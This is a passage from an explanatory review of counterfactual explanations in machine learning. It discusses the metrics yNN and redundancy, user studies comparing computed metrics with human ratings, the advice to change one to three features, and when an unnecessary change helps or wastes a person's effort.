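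Gemou and colleagues then tested how well boundary distance and local support predict the outcome of the search on examples not used to fit the prediction. Boundary distance predicted the outcome much better than the model's accuracy or training loss did, and adding local support to boundary distance improved the predictions further. Values of $k$ from 5 to 50 gave similar results.

Their evidence on where the searches ended is weaker. They divided successful changes of prediction into those that reached a well-supported region and those that did not, and found that models with more successes overall also had more supported ones. They take this as a sign that good counterfactuals depend on support, but supported successes are a subset of all successes, so the two rates would tend to rise together anyway.

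A small demonstration compared an ordinary search with one that added a penalty for distance from the target class. The ordinary search failed to turn an 8 into a 3 and stopped at a distance of 11.32 from examples of a 3, while the search with the penalty succeeded and ended at 6.06. The second search also used different step sizes and a different radius, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

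The study did not calculate yNN, and it used embeddings instead of loan applications or census records. It also measured both quantities at the starting point, whereas yNN is measured at the counterfactual. Its results are still evidence against relying on one number for both properties. Retraining can change yNN by moving the boundary and changing the neighbours' predictions, even though the neighbours and their true outcomes stay the same.

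Separate measurements would also help someone improve a counterfactual with a low yNN. Going further past the boundary should raise yNN if many favourable people are just beyond the counterfactual, but if the nearest ones are far away in another direction, the search needs to go that way instead. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the DASH tables, because yNN-dist covers all training points, whatever their prediction. For most of DASH's HELOC counterfactuals under L2, yNN-dist is the distance to five people with the unfavourable prediction, so the distance to the nearest favourable person is unknown.

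## Whether such scores match what people want from an explanation

Researchers can compute redundancy and yNN for thousands of counterfactuals in minutes, but user studies are slow and expensive, so most researchers have relied on computed scores. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and found that researchers had tested only about a fifth of them on users. Only seven of the papers compared methods in a user study.

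### Seven metrics compared with people's ratings

In March 2026, researchers at Bielefeld University published *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, which compares common metrics with human ratings of the same counterfactuals. They trained models to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is, and whether a patient has heart disease. They then chose 85 successful counterfactuals for these models that covered a wide range of metric values.

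The researchers recruited 167 people online. Each person rated 12 counterfactuals, and each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants saw a short description and a table showing the original data next to the counterfactual, with the changed features highlighted. They judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Answers to the five questions were so closely related that the researchers also averaged them into a combined score.

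They calculated seven metrics for each counterfactual:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed |
| Proximity | L1 distance from the factual |
| Closeness | Average L1 distance to the five nearest training points |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | Whether a second model also assigns the counterfactual to the desired class |
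| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class, divided by distance to the predicted class |
| Completeness | How much of the importance of the model's top five features the changes cover |

Across all 85 counterfactuals, sparsity and closeness were barely correlated with the combined score, with coefficients between −0.1 and 0.1. The same was true of every other metric except the trust score, whose correlation of 0.307 accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in ratings.

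The correlations differed between the datasets, which the overall figures don't show. On the mushroom data, sparsity, closeness, proximity and diversity correlated negatively with satisfaction, sufficient detail and the combined score (−0.38 to −0.64). On the obesity data, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively with several ratings (0.37 to 0.52). None of the correlations on the heart data was statistically significant.

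The researchers conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a lower number was a better rating. The conclusion is right if the researchers reversed the scale before calculating the correlations, but they do not mention doing so. Without a reversal, the negative correlations would mean that people preferred mushroom counterfactuals with more changes.

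The published averages suggest that the scale was still in its original direction. Understandability averaged 1.87, the lowest of the five. On the original scale, this means people mostly found the explanations understandable, which is likely for a short table with highlighted changes, while on a reversed scale it would mean they mostly did not. The direction of the preferences is therefore uncertain, but the overall correlations are weak either way.

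### Combining the metrics did not help much

Several weak metrics might predict ratings well together. The researchers tested all 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics with five types of prediction model, and measured the results by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \hat r_i)^2}{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2},$$

where $r_i$ is a counterfactual's actual rating, $\hat r_i$ the predicted rating and $\bar r$ the average rating. A value of 1 is a perfect prediction, and a negative value is worse than guessing the average every time. Linear regression had a mean of −1.253. Random forests did best, but their mean was still −0.474. In the example that the paper describes in detail, satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the best random forest used three metrics and reached 0.33.

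These failures are weaker evidence than they look, because each dataset had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals. A model for the heart data, for example, was trained on 20 and tested on the other five. With up to seven metrics and 20 examples, a regression can easily fit accidental patterns. The best result is also likely to be partly luck, because it is the highest of 127 values.

The counterfactuals' combined scores also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the four-point scale. All 85 came from the same method, and all succeeded. A metric that separates good methods from terrible ones could fail to rank such similar explanations. The researchers calculate that they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 within one dataset, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

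### What carries over to redundancy and yNN

The study did not test redundancy or yNN. Sparsity counts every change, while the related measure of redundancy counts only the changes that one can undo individually.

Participants saw which features had changed, but they could not tell which changes were redundant because they could not query the model. Their ratings can show whether people like short explanations, but not whether they object to unnecessary changes once they know about them. Participants also did not have to act on the advice, and nobody could make a mushroom edible by changing its smell. The questions did not ask about effort.

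Closeness and yNN both use the five nearest points, but closeness measures only how far away they are and yNN only how the model classifies them. The poor result for closeness is therefore weak evidence about yNN. The trust score is more similar to yNN because it compares distances to different classes, although it uses the training data's classes instead of the model's predictions for neighbours. Doubling all the distances would change neither yNN nor the trust score. The trust score's correlation of 0.307 is the best indirect evidence that something like yNN matters to people, but because the direction of the scale is unclear, it doesn't show whether they liked or disliked high trust scores.

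The oracle score, which checks whether a second model agrees, is a simple test of whether a counterfactual would still hold if the model changed. It had almost no correlation with the ratings. People can't see whether another model would agree, so they may rate a fragile counterfactual highly.

### Which qualities predicted satisfaction

Domnich (2025), in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, asked which perceived qualities of an explanation go with satisfaction. The dissertation uses 30 scenarios based on the Adult census data and a diabetes dataset. Two counterfactual methods generated most of them, and Domnich's team wrote others by hand to include extreme cases, such as an increase in income from 1,000 to 1,000,000. After excluding 10 careless respondents, the team had ratings of all 30 scenarios from 196 people.

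Respondents rated satisfaction and six other qualities from 1 to 6, and complexity from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex). A linear regression then estimated how much satisfaction rises with each quality when the others stay the same:

| Quality | Meaning | Rise in satisfaction per point |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The changes would bring about the desired outcome | 0.36 |
| Feasibility | The changes are practical and realistic | 0.36 |
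| Completeness | The explanation is sufficient | 0.17 |
| Complexity | The level of detail | 0.08 |
| Consistency | The parts do not contradict one another | 0.07 |
| Fairness | The explanation is unbiased and avoids sensitive features | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Understandability | The wording is clear | −0.07 |

For example, if an extra change makes advice seem one point more complete but one point less feasible, the regression predicts that satisfaction falls by 0.36 − 0.17 = 0.19 points. The small positive figure for complexity suggests that people did not simply want the shortest explanation, but a straight-line model cannot show where an explanation becomes too long.

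The seven qualities together explained about 76 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, far more than the computed metrics did in the 2026 study. The comparison favours the ratings, because the same person supplied both the satisfaction rating and the ratings used to predict it. Someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on every quality, and nearly all the qualities were positively correlated. Trust is also close to satisfaction by definition, since respondents rated satisfaction by whether a scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome".

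Neither redundancy nor yNN measures feasibility, so the counterfactual that raises income to a million could score perfectly on both. Trust in this sense means believing that the advice will work, and people form that belief without knowing how the model classifies similar cases.

Domnich also trained language models to predict whether the average ratings were low, medium or high. On unseen scenarios, the best model, a version of Llama 3, was right 81 per cent of the time. It was more accurate on satisfaction (88 per cent) and complexity (83 per cent) than on feasibility (67 per cent) and trust (50 per cent), the two qualities most closely tied to satisfaction.

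### The advice to change one to three features

*Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic CounterFactuals (ONB-MACF)* recommends changing only one to three features, but acknowledges that researchers disagree on the best number. It cites Keane and colleagues, who are much more tentative and write that the preference for sparse explanations rests on intuition, sometimes with a loose reference to the limits of human memory. Few papers give a specific number, and those numbers range from one or two changes to between 8 and 30.

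Keane and Smyth (2020) gave an earlier version of the advice in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, where they define a good counterfactual as one with at most two changes. They base this on research showing that people learning to classify unfamiliar items prefer examples that differ in one feature, unless they know that some features depend on each other. Keane and Smyth acknowledge that nobody had specifically tested the argument for sparsity in explainable AI.

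Direct evidence comes from two 2020 papers by Förster, Klier and colleagues at the University of Ulm, *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence* and *Fostering Human Agency*. According to Keane and colleagues, people rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with one. *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence* had 164 participants and found that concreteness, coherence and relevance were decisive. It compared explanations from different methods, so they may have differed in more than length.

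Based on these results, Keane and colleagues propose a limit of three changes as a rough definition of a good counterfactual, and expect the best number to vary between kinds of data. The experiments therefore give some support to the upper limit in the popular advice, but they are also evidence against one change as the ideal.

The limit is also hard to meet with real people's data. Keane and Smyth compared pairs of cases from different classes in 20 common datasets. In nearly all the datasets, fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs differed in at most two features. Methods that return an existing record, such as FACE, will rarely produce an explanation this short.

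A limit on the number of changes does not replace the redundancy count. The earlier loan counterfactual with three changes meets the limit, although the smaller loan alone would have been enough.

### When an unnecessary change helps

An unnecessary change can protect someone whose plans may go wrong. Suppose an applicant would get her loan by either paying off a credit card or saving a larger deposit, and has an independent 80 per cent chance of managing each. A counterfactual with both changes has a redundancy of 2. If she attempts both, her chance of approval is

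$$1 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.96,$$

compared with 0.80 if she attempts only one. The price is that 64 per cent of the time she manages both and did one of them for nothing.

If she has time to try one change first, she can reach the same 96 per cent and will need the second change only 20 per cent of the time. The lender would therefore do better to present the changes as two alternatives than to combine them in one counterfactual. Combining them makes sense mainly when she has a deadline and can't wait to see whether the first change works.

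Some redundant changes offer no protection against refusal. Suppose a linear model's score for a counterfactual is 0.5 above the threshold, and one redundant change adds 0.4 to the score while another subtracts 0.3. Without the first, the margin would shrink to 0.1. Without the second, it would grow to 0.8. Each adds 1 to the redundancy count, although the first widens the margin and the second narrows it, making refusal more likely. Reporting how much each redundant change adds to the score would distinguish them.

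An extra change may also take no extra effort because it comes with a necessary one, as in the earlier example of income and tenure. Domnich treats a rise in both working hours and income as a coherent scenario. If an applicant raises her income by working longer hours, removing the hours from the explanation would save her no work. But if she could get a raise without working longer, listing longer hours as a condition would mislead her. The explanation could instead describe them as likely to come with the higher income.

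### When it wastes effort

In *Capturing Users' Reality*, Förster, Hühn and colleagues describe a rejected borrower whose explanation involves major changes to all her attributes when a slightly higher income would be enough. They consider such an explanation incoherent, even if it describes a realistic person, because it does not fit her situation.

What people want from a counterfactual depends partly on what the explanation is for. Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou argue in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* that people need different kinds of counterfactual to make a decision, understand a model or assess its robustness. A change that gives a borrower a useful margin can mislead an auditor about which features the model relies on.

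Experiments suggest that people tend to follow a counterfactual even when a quicker route exists. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos asked participants to act as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Participants had to choose courses to get each student accepted in as few semesters as possible. The algorithm behind the explanations had no information about when the college offered each course.

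Some participants received a counterfactual and others reason codes, a list of the features that had counted most in the decision. Both groups were about equally successful at getting students accepted. But when the timetable made the counterfactual's courses slow to complete, students whose counsellors had used it were accepted later. Most participants with counterfactuals focused on a successful application rather than a quick one. In a later experiment, participants who saw two counterfactuals got more students accepted than those who saw reason codes, but their students were again accepted later when the timetable was unfavourable.

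Upadhyay and colleagues did not test redundant changes, but their results suggest that if a counterfactual listed an unnecessary course, a counsellor following the list would have the student take it, perhaps delaying the student by a semester. Participants also liked reason codes least in every experiment, even where these led to earlier acceptance. Satisfaction ratings like those in the 2026 study and in Domnich's surveys therefore cannot show whether an explanation saves people time.
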